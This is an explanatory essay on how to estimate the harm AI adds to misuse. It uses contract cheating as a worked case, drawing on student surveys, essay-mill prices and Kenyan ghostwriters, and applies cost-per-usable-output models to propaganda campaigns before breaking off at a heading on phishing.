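# How Much AI Adds to Misuse When People Could Already Be Hired: Lessons from Contract Cheating

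## What marginal uplift means and why contract cheating is a good test

A student with an essay due can write it, ask a friend to write it, pay a stranger to write it, or have a chatbot write it. Universities generally treat the last three as cheating, and only the chatbot is new. How much harm the chatbot adds depends on what the student would have done without it. If the student would have written the essay, all of the harm from the cheating is extra. If the student would have paid a stranger, the essay would have been dishonest anyway, and the main difference is that the stranger doesn't get paid.

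Many of the AI misuses people fear, such as phishing emails, propaganda and break-ins to computer networks, were for sale before language models could help with them. Marginal uplift is the harm that AI adds to what people would have done without it. Estimating it is hard because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, and for most kinds of misuse there is little evidence to go on. Contract cheating, in which students submit work that someone else did, is an exception because researchers had been studying the market for hiring people to do this work for years before ChatGPT arrived.

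### Absolute risk, marginal risk and uplift

Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a kind of misuse, whatever tools people use for it. "Expected" has its statistical meaning here: take each possible outcome, multiply its harm by its probability, and add up the results. Marginal risk is a difference between two such totals:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the AI system − expected harm under the baseline*

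The baseline is the situation without the AI system, and it must be specified because it can be defined in several ways. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list four possible baselines: human performance on the same task, the state of the world in some earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a world with no modern AI from one where other models are already on the market. For the student with the essay, the natural starting point is the pre-AI baseline, which includes friends, paid writers and search engines but no chatbots.

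Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context. For essays, the reverse is closer to the truth. A survey can at least roughly estimate the total number of dishonest essays, but estimating how many AI adds requires some idea of what the same students would have done without it.

A human substitute is a person, paid or unpaid, who could do the harmful task in place of the AI. Policy writing on marginal risk has tended to compare AI with tools rather than people. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers centre their reasoning on marginal risk, and uses the search engine as its example of an earlier technology. Even the "human" baseline that Williams and colleagues mention only compares a model's performance with a person's, which can show that the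 model is good enough to replace the person but not whether anyone would have hired that person.

"Uplift" is a looser term. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that leading organisations use it in contradictory ways: the research institute RAND means any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors with real-world harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means gains from one model version to the next. Here it means the increase AI gives, over a stated baseline, in what a person can do, or in how often or how cheaply they can do it. When uplift is measured in harm, it is the same as marginal risk, and both equal expected harm with AI minus expected harm without it.

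Some researchers measure uplift as a ratio instead of a difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes U = (performance of human with AI) ÷ (performance of human alone), where the human alone still has web search and other ordinary resources. A value of 1 means the AI made no difference, and 5 means a fivefold gain. If the person could not do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. U is therefore infinite for a student who cannot write a passable essay on macroeconomics but gets one from a chatbot. The ratio correctly reflects that the student could not write the essay unaided, but it leaves out that the same student could have bought one years earlier. It also doesn't account for how many students there are.

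### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 students each owe one essay, and count every dishonest essay as one unit of harm. The figures are invented.

| Who wrote the dishonest essays | Without chatbots | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Paid writer | 20 | 5 |
| Friend or relative | 10 | 0 |
| Chatbot | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 30 | 105 |

Someone who counts AI misuse will report 100 essays. Of these, 25 are substitution, because the students would otherwise have used a paid writer or a friend. The other 75 are new demand, misuse that would not have happened without AI. The absolute risk is 105 essays and the marginal risk is 105 − 30 = 75, so the count of AI essays overstates the marginal risk by a third.

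The opposite mistake is to say that students could always buy essays, so the chatbot changes nothing. They could. In the left-hand column 970 of them didn't, whether because of the price, the fear of getting caught, or plain scruple, and the baseline has to record what people would have done and not what was open to them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper on AI models that anyone can download, give a case of each kind. A model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia only duplicates a risk that already exists. Faked sexual images of real people also existed before, thanks to Photoshop, and there Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable, because image models put the fakes within reach of people with no skill at editing. (Their full method for such judgements has six steps.)

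New demand can also come from people who were already cheating. If the same 30 students each cheat on four essays instead of one, the total rises from 30 to 120 and the marginal risk is 90. Marginal risk can be negative too. Suppose that, in the table's example, markers catch four in five of the chatbot essays and none of the others, and that an essay does no harm once caught. The chatbot column then comes to 20 + 5 = 25 units against a baseline of 30, so the chatbot has slightly reduced the harm.

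Four factors have the most effect on the gap between the columns. The first is how much money, time and trouble it takes to get help from AI compared with a person. The second is scale, or how many more acts of misuse take place once each one is easy. The computing educator Michael Kölling, interviewed for *The Robots are Here* (Prather, Becker and colleagues, 2023), thought that scale was the new part and that the underlying problems were old. The third is skill, or how able a person must be to carry out the task with the help available. AI can lower this minimum, called the "skill floor". The fourth is detection, or the chance that somebody notices, which affects both the harm from each act and how many people dare to try.

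### What counts as contract cheating

Clarke and Lancaster (2006) coined the term "contract cheating" in *Eliminating The Successor To Plagiarism?*, defining it as the submission for academic credit of work that the student has paid a contractor to write. "Term paper mills" were already selling ready-made and custom papers on university campuses in the 1970s. Their successors are essay mills, businesses that sell written assignments to students. According to *Contracting to cheat in higher education*, guidance from the UK's Quality Assurance Agency, these companies supply more than essays and commonly pass the work on to individual writers.

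Draper and Newton (2017), in *A legal approach to tackling contract cheating?*, use a wider definition because they needed one that could support a criminal offence. It describes a relationship between a student, a university and a third party who completes the student's assessment when the rules do not permit it. The third party may be a friend or family member, and the work may be anything from an essay to a PhD or an exam sat in the student's place. "Completes" means contributing enough to leave reasonable doubt about whose work it is. They added this test because a UK minister had objected that an earlier bill might catch study guides and private tutors.

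The marginal risk depends on whether the definition of contract cheating requires payment. In the table, counting only paid writers lowers the baseline from 30 to 20 and raises the marginal risk from 75 to 85, even though students' behavior is the same.

There is more dispute over whether a chatbot can count as the third party. The European Network for Academic Integrity's *CONTRACT CHEATING* (2022), a glossary entry from two months before ChatGPT's release, refers to an undeclared or unauthorised third party, paid or not, which leaves the question open. Deakin University in Australia has since added AI tools to its definition. The University of Bristol's *Contract cheating*, a guidance page for students, also generally counts the use of AI, even free AI, because the student is instructing a third party to do the work.

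Prather and colleagues disagree. Academic publishers refuse to list an AI system as an author, since it cannot take responsibility for a text, and hold the user responsible instead. If the user is the author, they argue, then nobody else wrote the essay, and a student who uses a chatbot against the rules is like one who takes a calculator into an exam that forbids them. They would classify the offence as using "unauthorised resources". This account of authorship is reasonable, but it matters little for measuring harm. A degree certifies that a student has learned something, and that certification is equally false whether a ghostwriter or a chatbot produced the essay.

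Students are also unsure whether some uses of AI count as cheating at all. In *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, Newton (2025) asked 733 UK undergraduates, and 9.4 percent said they had used AI tools but did not know if it was cheating, slightly more than the share who admitted to cheating. One respondent had a chatbot turn research notes into a first draft and called it cheating, while another had it write an essay plan and said it was not. In August 2026, eCampus News (2026) was still arguing that universities could not respond intelligently while they used one label for every form of misconduct.

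Definitions like these can show a trend in contract cheating even when the total amount of cheating hasn't changed. When students take up ChatGPT, contract cheating jumps under Deakin's definition but may fall under Prather and colleagues', as customers leave the essay mills. The simplest remedy is to keep "contract cheating" for work done by another person, call unauthorised chatbot use "AI cheating", and add the two together on each side of the subtraction.

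### Why the case is informative

Students could already order essays from people online. Draper and Newton describe a typical site, where the customer could specify the grade, referencing style and delivery date, and ask to see drafts. Swansea University, summarising its own researchers' work, puts the average delivery time at under five days, with a quarter of orders arriving within 24 hours. A court case in New Zealand revealed that one company, Assignments4U, had taken in more than NZ$1.1 million over five years. Some of the trade was publicly visible. Clarke and Lancaster monitored RentACoder, a site where people also commissioned computer programs for legitimate purposes, and identified 12.3 percent of the requests for bids as contract cheating.

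Researchers have also surveyed students about their own cheating for decades. *Accused* (2023), a paper on students' responses to allegations of using ChatGPT, cites a systematic review that covers such surveys back to 1978. Self-reports of cheating have obvious weaknesses, but few other kinds of misuse have comparable data.

The change came in November 2022 with the release of ChatGPT, which could produce in seconds an essay that, according to *Academic Integrity in the Age of AI*, would have taken a person several hours. *Accused* says contract cheating has become "near-instantaneous and free". When the price of a service falls suddenly and sharply, economists can learn how many people wanted it all along.

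Comparing 2019 with 2023 does not isolate the effect of AI, because the pandemic had moved students to online learning shortly before AI tools arrived. There are also few students left who don't use AI to serve as a comparison group. In a 2026 survey reported by eCampus News, 95 percent of UK undergraduates used AI, though many of them presumably did so within the rules.

### Where it is unlike graver misuse

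One bought essay does little damage. For Draper and Newton, the public interest lies in cases such as health workers, engineers and lawyers who paid others for the work behind their qualifications. That harm appears late and is spread over a great many acts, so estimating it is largely a matter of counting. With a weapon or an attack on a power grid, only a handful of people may ever try, and one success could outweigh everything else. If each essay counts as one unit of harm, as in the worked example, 75 extra essays add 75 units. A model that raises the chance of a million-unit disaster by one in a thousand adds 1,000 units of expected harm, even though most of the time nobody would see any difference.

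Such fields have no customers to survey, so researchers establish the baseline by experiment. They give AI to some participants and withhold it from a control arm, and the resources the control arm may use define the baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a large recent trial on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. Its organisers invited over 7,000 people, ended up with 527 usable "red teams" of non-experts, and compared an unreleased model with existing public tools, which in practice meant internet access. Keeping AI out of the control arm is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that control participants may use a chatbot after hours. A control arm with internet access also doesn't measure what people could do by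 hiring someone.

Hiring someone to write an essay was unusually easy. Google had stopped accepting advertisements for essay mills in 2007, at least officially, but Draper and Newton could still find them with a simple search ten years later. Someone who wants help with a serious crime has to find a willing specialist, who may refuse, take the money and vanish, or go to the police. Because human help is mostly out of reach, the same amount of help from an AI system would add more than it does for essays. But AI would add less where a crime takes more than text. A chatbot can supply a whole essay, whereas a pathogen also takes materials and laboratory work, and Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that information might not be the main barrier there.

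## The human market before AI: how large it was and how well it was measured

In the worked example, 30 of the 1,000 students handed in somebody else's essay before chatbots existed. That number was invented, and a real one is hard to find because nobody keeps a record. Essay mills rarely disclose their sales, their customers have good reason to keep quiet, and universities know only about the few students they catch. Curtis (2021) reports in *1 in 10 university students getting away with online cheating* that MyMaster, a widely reported Australian contract cheating scandal, involved less than 0.2 percent of students even at the worst-affected universities, while at least ten times as many admit to contract cheating in surveys. Most estimates of the human market therefore start from students' own reports.

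### What students admitted

Newton, who later ran the 2025 survey of UK undergraduates, systematically reviewed these surveys in 2018. He looked for studies in English that asked students in higher education whether they had ever paid someone else to do all or part of an assignment, and that reported both the sample size and the percentage who said yes. He excluded questions about paying for exams, whether students would ever cheat, and how much they thought other people cheated. He did include nineteen samples with looser wording such as "purchased or obtained", which let students who had paid nothing truthfully say yes, but their results did not differ significantly from the rest. Where a survey asked how often students had paid for work, Newton counted everyone who had done it at least once.

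This left 71 samples from 65 studies, covering 54,514 students between 1978 and 2016. Of these students, 1,919 (3.52 percent) admitted to paying for work. The rate ranged from zero in seven samples to 45.8 percent among 120 students in Ghana. In samples from 2014 on, the average was 15.7 percent, which Newton scaled up to 31 million students worldwide.

The 15.7 percent figure is more striking but less reliable. According to the review's appendix, it rests on just 12 samples totaling 2,369 students. The rate was 0.9 percent in the one American sample and 3.4 percent in the one Australian sample, but ranged from about 19 to 38 percent in those from Turkey, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Ethiopia and Georgia. Most of the larger studies in the full set came from North America, so part of the jump may reflect a change in where researchers ran their surveys. Newton recognized this problem and pointed out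 that it is hardly reassuring, because if paid cheating had always been common outside North America, there may have been no rise, but the historic average would be too low.

A second reason to doubt that essay buying in particular was growing is that cheating of every kind may have been. Newton found a moderate correlation (0.37) between the year of a survey and the share of students who admitted to paying for work. But the most common form of cheating in each survey also became more common over time, and samples with more of one tended to have more of the other. The increase could also mean that students had become more willing to admit to paying for work, which can't be distinguished from a real increase using a survey.

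Other evidence points the other way. In *Guy Curtis*, a Universitas interview, Curtis says three long-running studies show plagiarism and cheating falling between 1990 and 2019. The biggest drop was in copying and pasting, which he attributes to text-matching software and better teaching of referencing. Studies that repeat the same questions are usually better evidence of a trend than unrelated surveys, but a fall in copying and pasting is weak evidence about essay buying. *How Prevalent is Contract Cheating* (Curtis and Clare, 2017) pooled a handful of samples on contract cheating itself and found an average of 3.5 percent, almost the same as Newton's historic figure. Newton notes that these data showed no obvious increase over time.

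Newton thought that these figures were probably too low. Over 70 percent of the samples were made up of volunteers. In the 39 samples for which Newton could work out or estimate a response rate, only 5.86 percent of the students approached had answered, and for more than half of all the samples there was no sign that the researchers had clearly promised anonymity. Students who could be expelled for buying an essay have good reason to ignore such a survey, or to lie. People who volunteer for surveys also tend to be older, female and well educated, while the students who admit to the most cheating tend to be young and male. This is a good argument that the true figure was higher, but we can't tell from it how much higher.

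### Help from friends and classmates

Newton's review covers only paid work. Bretag, Harper and colleagues (2018) also asked about unpaid help in *Contract cheating: a survey of Australian university students*. In late 2016 they surveyed students at eight universities and received 14,086 responses, from only 4.38 percent of the students there. Of the respondents, 5.78 percent had engaged in at least one of five kinds of contract cheating.

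That headline figure is a poor baseline for essays, because four of the five kinds of cheating it counts involve exams, and two of those four consist of helping someone else cheat. The relevant figure is the 2.2 percent of students who admitted to obtaining an assignment in order to submit it. Among the 286 of them who answered a follow-up question, 68.5 percent had submitted the work.

Students paid for this help in only 38 of 286 cases (13.3 percent). When Bretag and colleagues asked who had supplied the assignment, current and former students made up 41.1 percent of the answers, friends or family 35 percent, and professional services, or essay mills, 7 percent. The 38 paid cases represent about 0.3 percent of all students who answered the question about obtaining assignments, less than a tenth of Newton's historic average.

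The supply of free help was also much larger than the amount of cheating. Of the students, 27.2 percent had given somebody else a completed assignment, about twelve times as many as admitted to obtaining one to submit. Bretag and colleagues did not count giving as cheating, since the giver may have meant the assignment as an example to learn from, and they did not ask what became of the work. Some recipients presumably did learn from it, while others may have submitted it and not admitted doing so.

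Access to friends seems to have made cheating more likely. Students who studied entirely online made up 9.3 percent of all respondents but only 4.3 percent of those who had cheated, even though nobody on campus knows them or sees them work. Bretag and colleagues suggest that distance cut them off from the classmates who usually provided help. If so, many of these students did not turn to an essay mill instead, though one was just as easy to reach from home.

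### Paying students to tell the truth

In a 2022 paper, Curtis and colleagues tried to measure how much students were hiding. They surveyed 4,098 students at six Australian universities and six independent colleges. For each survey, they donated to a charity of the student's choice, and they told half of the students that the charity would get more if their answers were more truthful.

Curtis and colleagues used the economist Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", which scores anonymous answers without checking whether each one is true. Students answer the question and also predict how others will answer it. Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’* (2021) explains that an answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose students predict, on average, that 3 percent will admit to buying an essay, and 6 percent do. "Yes"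 scores well because it is twice as common as expected, while "no" scores badly because it is slightly rarer than expected, at 94 percent instead of 97.

This rewards honesty because people tend to think their own behavior is more common than others think it is. A student who has bought essays will expect others to underestimate the number of buyers, and so will expect "yes" to be surprisingly common. The same reasoning favors "no" for a student who has never bought one.

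With the incentive, 2.46 times as many students admitted to submitting work they had paid someone to write. Curtis and colleagues then combined these admissions with students' guesses about how many others cheated in this way and how many of the cheaters would admit it. For example, if 2 percent of students admit to buying essays and students think only one buyer in four would admit it, the second guess implies a true rate of 8 percent. The study's actual estimates were that 7.9 percent of students bought and submitted custom-written work and 11.4 percent submitted ready-made work from commercial file-sharing sites.

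The correction may be too small, but there is some evidence that false confessions did not inflate it. Peer Community In, a platform where researchers review each other's work, cautions that people may not understand or believe that honesty pays under this method, in which case the incentive would have drawn out only some of the missing confessions. It could also have produced false ones, from students who thought that a "yes" would earn more for charity. But the incentive made little difference to how many students admitted to file-sharing, which Times Higher Education reports they saw as more acceptable. If students had been saying "yes" just to raise money, the file-sharing figure should have gone up too.

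The guesses about other students are weaker evidence because, although students may know more than their lecturers do, much of what they know is rumor. Earlier Australian surveys had found that about 2 percent of students admitted to paying for work. Multiplying that by 2.46 gives about 5 percent, and the rest of the 7.9 percent depends on what students believed about each other.

### From students to essays

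These studies imply very different numbers of paying customers per 1,000 students: about 3 in Bretag and colleagues, 35 in Newton's historic average, 79 in Curtis and colleagues, and 157 in Newton's samples from 2014 on. The populations differ, so the figures needn't agree. But Bretag and Curtis both surveyed Australian universities only a few years apart, and the Curtis figure is more than 25 times the Bretag figure.

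The baseline in the worked example was a number of essays, which none of these estimates provides. The surveys mostly asked whether a student had ever cheated in this way, which could mean once in four years or once a week. Curtis and Clare found that 62.5 percent of contract cheats had done it more than once. Repeat use was rarer in the survey by Bretag and colleagues, where 79.4 percent of those who had obtained assignments had done so once or twice, and 2.9 percent ten times or more. Taking the middle of each range, and ten for the top group, gives an average of a little over two assignments each. The 15 heaviest users, out of 204, would account for more than a quarter of the total. A survey that misses a few such people will badly underestimate the number of essays even if it gets the number of cheats about right.

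Sales figures provide a rough check on the figure of 31 million students. Newton cites a 2014 estimate by Owings and Nelson that the essay industry took in more than $100 million a year. At about $63 for a 2,000-word essay, a typical price on one cheap site in 2016, that is about 1.6 million essays a year. If 31 million students each bought one essay over a four-year degree, they would buy nearly 8 million a year. This gap is a reason to treat the 31 million with caution, though the two figures could both be right, because the revenue estimate is a minimum and leaves out cash that passes between classmates.

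### Prices and quality

The $63 comes from Lancaster (2018), *Profiling the international academic ghost writers*, a study of Fiverr, a website where people sell small services. Lancaster searched the site for "write essay" in June 2016 and found 96 active sellers. They charged US$31.73 per 1,000 words, less than traditional essay mills, and had together sold about $270,000 worth of essays. The shortest advertised turnaround was 12 hours, according to Chuniversiteit, a blog that summarises computing research.

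When Lancaster repeated the search in October 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, the average advertised price on the site had fallen by about four-fifths in a little over two years. It was now $5.73 per 1,000 words, or about $11 for a 2,000-word essay. Lancaster recorded each seller's cheapest option, so many customers will have paid more. The number of active sellers had more than doubled, and only two of the sellers from 2016 were still there.

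Amigud and Lancaster studied 1,579 Twitter messages about paying for assignments, and students offered an average of $33.32 per 1,000 words, according to Times Higher Education's *Contract cheating requests ‘blatant and wide-ranging’* (2019). This is close to the 2016 Fiverr price but nearly six times the 2018 price. Perhaps these students did not know about the cheapest sellers, or did not trust them.

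Several researchers have bought essays and computer programs to test their quality. According to Lancaster's summary of this work, high quality was available, but a purchase was more likely to earn a mark near the pass line, whatever the seller had promised, and some failed. Customers' reviews were more mixed. *Contract Cheating in the Gig Economy*, a post on Lancaster's website, found hints of plagiarism in the feedback on very cheap essays, but also students who reported marks as high as 95 percent and a repeat customer who had bought about 10,000 words in total for $100. Such reviews probably make the sellers look better than they were, because sellers could delete a gig, along with its bad reviews, and start again.

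The essays students bought from human writers were often mediocre, though an essay that barely passes is still enough for many students. A baseline that assumes an expert ghostwriter wrote every order would therefore overstate the quality students could get.

### The writers in Kenya

Kenya was the most common location for sellers in both of Lancaster's searches. For *The White-Collar Hustle*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Walker (2019) interviewed 27 current and former writers there and surveyed over 200. Most were students or recent graduates, and they called the job "academic writing". Walker cites an estimate of 20,000 such writers in Kenya.

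The writers typically earned $2 to $5 for a page of 300 to 400 words, or about $5 to $17 per 1,000 words. More than half of those surveyed made between $10 and $50 a week, and about a third worked 30 hours a week or more. The hours were often bad because the customers lived in other time zones. Moses, a diploma student, wrote from 11 at night until 4:30 in the morning, slept for three hours and went to class. Simon, who had trained in tourism, wrote about religion, political science and black history, and got up at three in the morning when a customer wanted urgent changes. Several writers said their own grades had suffered.

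Several middlemen often stood between the writer and the student. Established writers passed work on to friends and kept a share of the fee. One charged about $10 for an assignment and paid the person who wrote it $2. The websites could also take as much as half of the fee, according to the BBC's *The Kenyans who are helping the world to cheat*, which was published before chatbots took much of this work away. David, a writer interviewed for the article, earned 250 shillings ($2.28) a page and could produce 15 pages in a day. He had written around 360 essays in two years while studying for his own degree.

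Ninety percent of the writers who answered Walker's question about satisfaction rated the work three or four out of five, and many valued the flexibility, which suggests that the work was not purely exploitative. Kenya had many more graduates than graduate jobs, so the alternative was often no income.

Before AI, the supply of writers could grow easily. In the survey, 77 percent of current writers had come to the work through a friend or relative, who often trained them as well, and some complained of too much competition for too few orders. Together with the falling prices on Fiverr, this suggests that a shortage of writers was not what limited contract cheating. If more students had wanted essays, Kenya alone could probably have supplied many more.

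### What held buyers back

To buy an essay, a student needed money and a way to send it abroad, which could matter as much as having the money. Newton describes a study at a Nigerian university that attributed the low rate of essay buying there partly to paper mills requiring a credit card, which few people had. In 2019, after pressure from the UK's education secretary, PayPal announced plans to stop handling payments for essay-writing services.

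Students could find a seller easily, but choosing one took more effort. On sites like Fiverr, they dealt directly with the writer, which kept prices down. According to Chuniversiteit's summary of Lancaster, they also had to spend more time finding, selecting and monitoring the person they hired. Essay mills did some of that work and charged for it.

The hardest part of buying an essay was knowing whether to trust the seller. Students couldn't judge the essay before ordering it, and perhaps not afterwards either. Reviews were unreliable because Kenyan writers bought and sold accounts with good ratings. The BBC spoke to one writer who had bought more than ten, some for as much as 500,000 shillings ($4,550). The profile pictures showed white faces and were often fake. A student who thought they were hiring a highly rated academic in Britain might get an undergraduate in Nairobi working through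 the night. Students also risked blackmail, since the seller knew what they had done.

Customers did have one protection in this market, as they usually paid in full only if they were satisfied. Walker describes this as the most characteristic hardship of the job, because a writer could finish and revise an essay and still receive nothing. The arrangement reduced students' risk of paying for bad work, but not their risk of getting caught.

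An experiment by Rigby and colleagues, which Newton describes, gives some indication of how many students these obstacles put off. They offered 90 UK undergraduates hypothetical choices about buying an essay, with different prices, grades and penalties. Half of the students were willing to buy in at least one scenario, and seven students, 7.8 percent of the total, were willing in every scenario. The sample is small and nobody had to spend any money, but the result fits with the idea that the actual buyers were a minority of those who might have bought on better terms.

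### Baselines for other kinds of misuse

Dozens of surveys had covered essay buying, and its prices were public, yet estimates of the share of students who did it range from about 0.3% to more than 15%. There is even less evidence on most other kinds of misuse. A baseline should therefore be given as a range, stating who is counted and over what period, because any error in it carries over into the estimate of marginal risk.

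The market was also changing before AI. Prices had been falling, the number of sellers had been growing, the pandemic had moved teaching online, and some governments had begun to ban the trade. The market would have kept changing without ChatGPT, so a baseline for 2026 has to be a forecast of what people would have done by then without AI, starting from the 2021 figures. The same applies to phishing and propaganda, where criminals and governments were also finding cheaper labor and better tools.

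Such a forecast requires some idea of cause and effect, such as how many more students cheat when essays become cheaper. *The Causes and Prevention of Commercial Contract Cheating* (2022), a review of studies of the human market published between 2012 and 2020, found many factors that correlate with cheating but very little evidence about what causes it.

Finally, the baseline has to include people who help for free. They are easy to overlook because they don't advertise or leave sales records, but in the Australian survey they supplied most of the assignments that students obtained. The same may be true of other kinds of misuse. Somebody who wants a fraudulent email in good English might ask a bilingual cousin, and a novice hacker might get advice on a forum. But this kind of help depends on whom a person knows. Before ChatGPT, a student who studied alone at home and had no friends to ask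 had to pay a stranger or do the work.

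## Cost: comparing the price of a machine with the price of a person

Four years before ChatGPT, some writers on Fiverr charged about $11 for a 2,000-word essay. A chatbot will write one for free. Neither the small difference between these prices nor their infinite ratio is a good measure of how much AI helps a student cheat, because price leaves out the time the student spends getting the essay and the chance that it will be too bad to submit.

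### The cost of one usable output

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) accounts for failures by dividing the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in four, and each attempt costs 10 cents. On average, a correct solution takes four attempts and costs 40 cents. If the model can never solve the problem, the cost is infinite.

Erol and colleagues also count hiring a human expert as an option, and look for the cheapest option. A new model's contribution is how much it lowers that minimum cost. A model that does a job for $5 contributes nothing if someone will already do it for $4. This is the same subtraction as in marginal risk, with dollars in place of harm.

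The method needs two changes before it fits misuse. Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert almost always succeeds, which isn't true of essay writers, so the human option needs its own probability. They also count only what the user pays for the model, although somebody has to write the prompts and check the results, just as somebody who hires a person has to find, brief and chase them. Adding the user's time gives:

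*cost of one usable output = (price + hours of the user's own time × value of an hour) ÷ probability that the output is good enough*

An hour is valued at what the user could have earned in that time, or would pay to have it free. The formula excludes the risk of punishment because that risk depends on who gets caught, not on what the work costs.

Dividing by the probability of success only works if the user can recognize a bad output, has time to get another, and has the same chance of success on each attempt. A propagandist who needs thousands of short posts comes close to meeting these conditions. A student whose essay is due tomorrow can't reorder from a seller who takes five days, and a student who knows too little to write the essay may not notice that it is bad. For these students, a bad essay means a failed assignment. A chatbot can produce a second essay in a minute, but it may well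 repeat the mistakes in the first, so trying again may help less than the formula implies.

### An essay from a person and an essay from a chatbot

Lancaster's 2016 figure of about $63 is a reasonable estimate of the price of a 2,000-word essay written by a person. Wendy Sutherland-Smith and Kevin Dullaghan bought 54 assignments from essay sites to test them. According to the extract in Coast Mountain College Library's *dangers of contract cheating*, 52 percent of them fell short of the pass mark, which leaves a 48 percent chance of a pass. According to the same extract, 30 percent of orders were poor, incomplete, off specification, late or in need of revision, so some buyers would have had to spend time complaining as well as ordering.

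In the table below, the figures with an asterisk are illustrative.

| | Typical Fiverr price, 2016 | Cheapest Fiverr offers, 2018 | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $63 | $11 | $0 |
| Student's own time | 2 hours* | 2 hours* | 1 hour* |
| Value of an hour | $10* | $10* | $10* |
| Chance of a pass | 48% | 48% | 80%* |
| Cost of one passing essay | $173 | $65 | $12.50 |

The chatbot essay costs about a fourteenth as much as the typical human one and a fifth as much as the cheapest. The 48 percent figure comes from essay sites, not Fiverr, and may make the cheapest sellers look better than they are. These ratios depend heavily on how much time the student spends. If the student spends five hours checking the chatbot's references and rewriting its paragraphs, a passing essay costs $62.50, almost as much as one from the cheapest human sellers.

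Most students would otherwise have written the essay themselves, so the comparison should include the cost of doing that. Suppose writing an essay takes 15 hours and earns a pass nine times in ten. If a student's time is worth $10 an hour, each pass costs $167, slightly less than a pass with a bought essay at the 2016 price. Buying would be cheaper only for students who value their time at more than about $10.50 an hour. Using a free chatbot takes one hour instead of 15 and earns a pass almost as often, so it is cheaper than writing for every student, however little they value their time. This calculation leaves out the value of what students learn by writing, which is presumably why some still write their own essays.

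### What language models save a propagandist

The same formula works for an influence operation, a campaign in which a government or other group posts under false identities to sway opinion. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) modeled whether language models would save such a campaign money. Some researchers had doubted they would, because human propagandists were already very cheap.

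In the model, a post written by a person costs the hourly wage, *w*, divided by the number of posts that person writes in an hour, *L*. Musser had to take both from a few press reports about Russia. The Internet Research Agency, which ran Russian influence operations, advertised jobs in 2014 and 2015 at roughly $2.86 to $9.53 an hour. In 2022, an apparently related group called Cyber Front Z offered a reporter who had applied for a job $1.41 to $2.78 an hour, and expected 200 comments per shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. An older report gave a quota of about 5 or 6 tweets an hour. Across these ranges, a post costs between 6 cents and $1.91, and 44 cents on average.

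Now suppose that a language model drafts the posts, and a person approves, lightly edits or rejects each one. Three more quantities come in:

- *α* is how many times faster a person can get through drafts than write posts. Musser used a range of 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers with AI coding tools.
- *p* is the share of drafts that are usable.
- *c* is the cost of running the model for one draft. At 2023 prices, Musser put it between $0.0006 and $0.024 for a post of about 40 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge.

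One usable post then costs:

*(w/αL + c) ÷ p*

This is again the cost of one usable output. The price is *c*, the reviewer spends 1/*αL* hours on each draft, and an hour is worth the wage.

With numbers from the middle of each range, a worker paid $5.47 an hour writes 15 posts an hour, at 36 cents each. The same worker can review a model's drafts six times as fast, or 90 an hour, at 6 cents each plus about a cent to run the model. If three in four drafts are usable, each usable post costs a little over 9 cents.

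The AI is worth using when a usable post costs less than one written by hand:

*(w/αL + c) ÷ p < w/L*

Multiplying both sides by *p* and dividing them by *w/L* gives the break-even reliability:

*p > 1/α + cL/w*

The last term is the cost of running the model as a fraction of the cost of writing by hand. It is usually small, so the threshold is roughly 1/*α*. If reviewing is four times as fast as writing, the AI saves money once more than about one draft in four is usable. Over Musser's range for *α*, 1/*α* averages 20 percent and the running cost adds about 4 percentage points, for a threshold of about 24 percent. This is close to the 25 percent that Musser found by drawing 10,000 random combinations of the inputs, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 51 percent. According to Musser's summary for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the AI was cheaper in nearly all of these simulations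 when half of its drafts were usable.

Musser estimates that if three drafts in four are usable, the AI cuts the cost of writing by over 67 percent and saves about $3 million on a campaign of 10 million tweets. The 95 percent interval for the savings is wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million, mainly because so little is known about wages and output. A campaign of that size is realistic, since Twitter attributed more than 10 million tweets to each of three countries in its partial records for October 2018 to December 2021.

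Musser also used the cost model to estimate how much an AI company could raise propagandists' costs by banning them. After each ban, a worker would need half an hour to two hours to open a new account. If the only alternative were writing by hand, the company would have to catch about 4 percent of all outputs to make its model not worth using. But if the propagandist can download an open model whose outputs are usable 70 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the company's model, the bans can add at most about $740,000 to the cost of the campaign, because beyond that point the propagandist would switch. This maximum depends on how much better the company's model is than the next-best option.

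Later models have made several of Musser's assumptions out of date. Running a model now costs far less, but even a free model would lower the break-even reliability only from about 25 to 20 percent. The assumed reliability of 75 percent now looks low for short posts. GPT-3, already old in 2023, had produced relevant articles in 16 of 18 attempts in an experiment that Musser cites.

The estimate depends most on the assumption that a person has to approve every post. Musser thought this would be true of most campaigns using 2023 models, but also calculated the cost without a reviewer. It falls from 44 cents a post to about 1 cent, a saving of 98 percent. A campaign that can run this way pays no wages for writing, and its break-even point no longer depends on how fast people review posts, which was the largest source of uncertainty.

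Even with better models, the evidence on wages remains thin, and writing is only part of the work. Musser notes that running a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing their content. Human propagandists also save time by pasting the same text repeatedly, so a model that writes each post from scratch may improve a campaign's quality more than it lowers the cost.

### Phishing emails by experts and by AI

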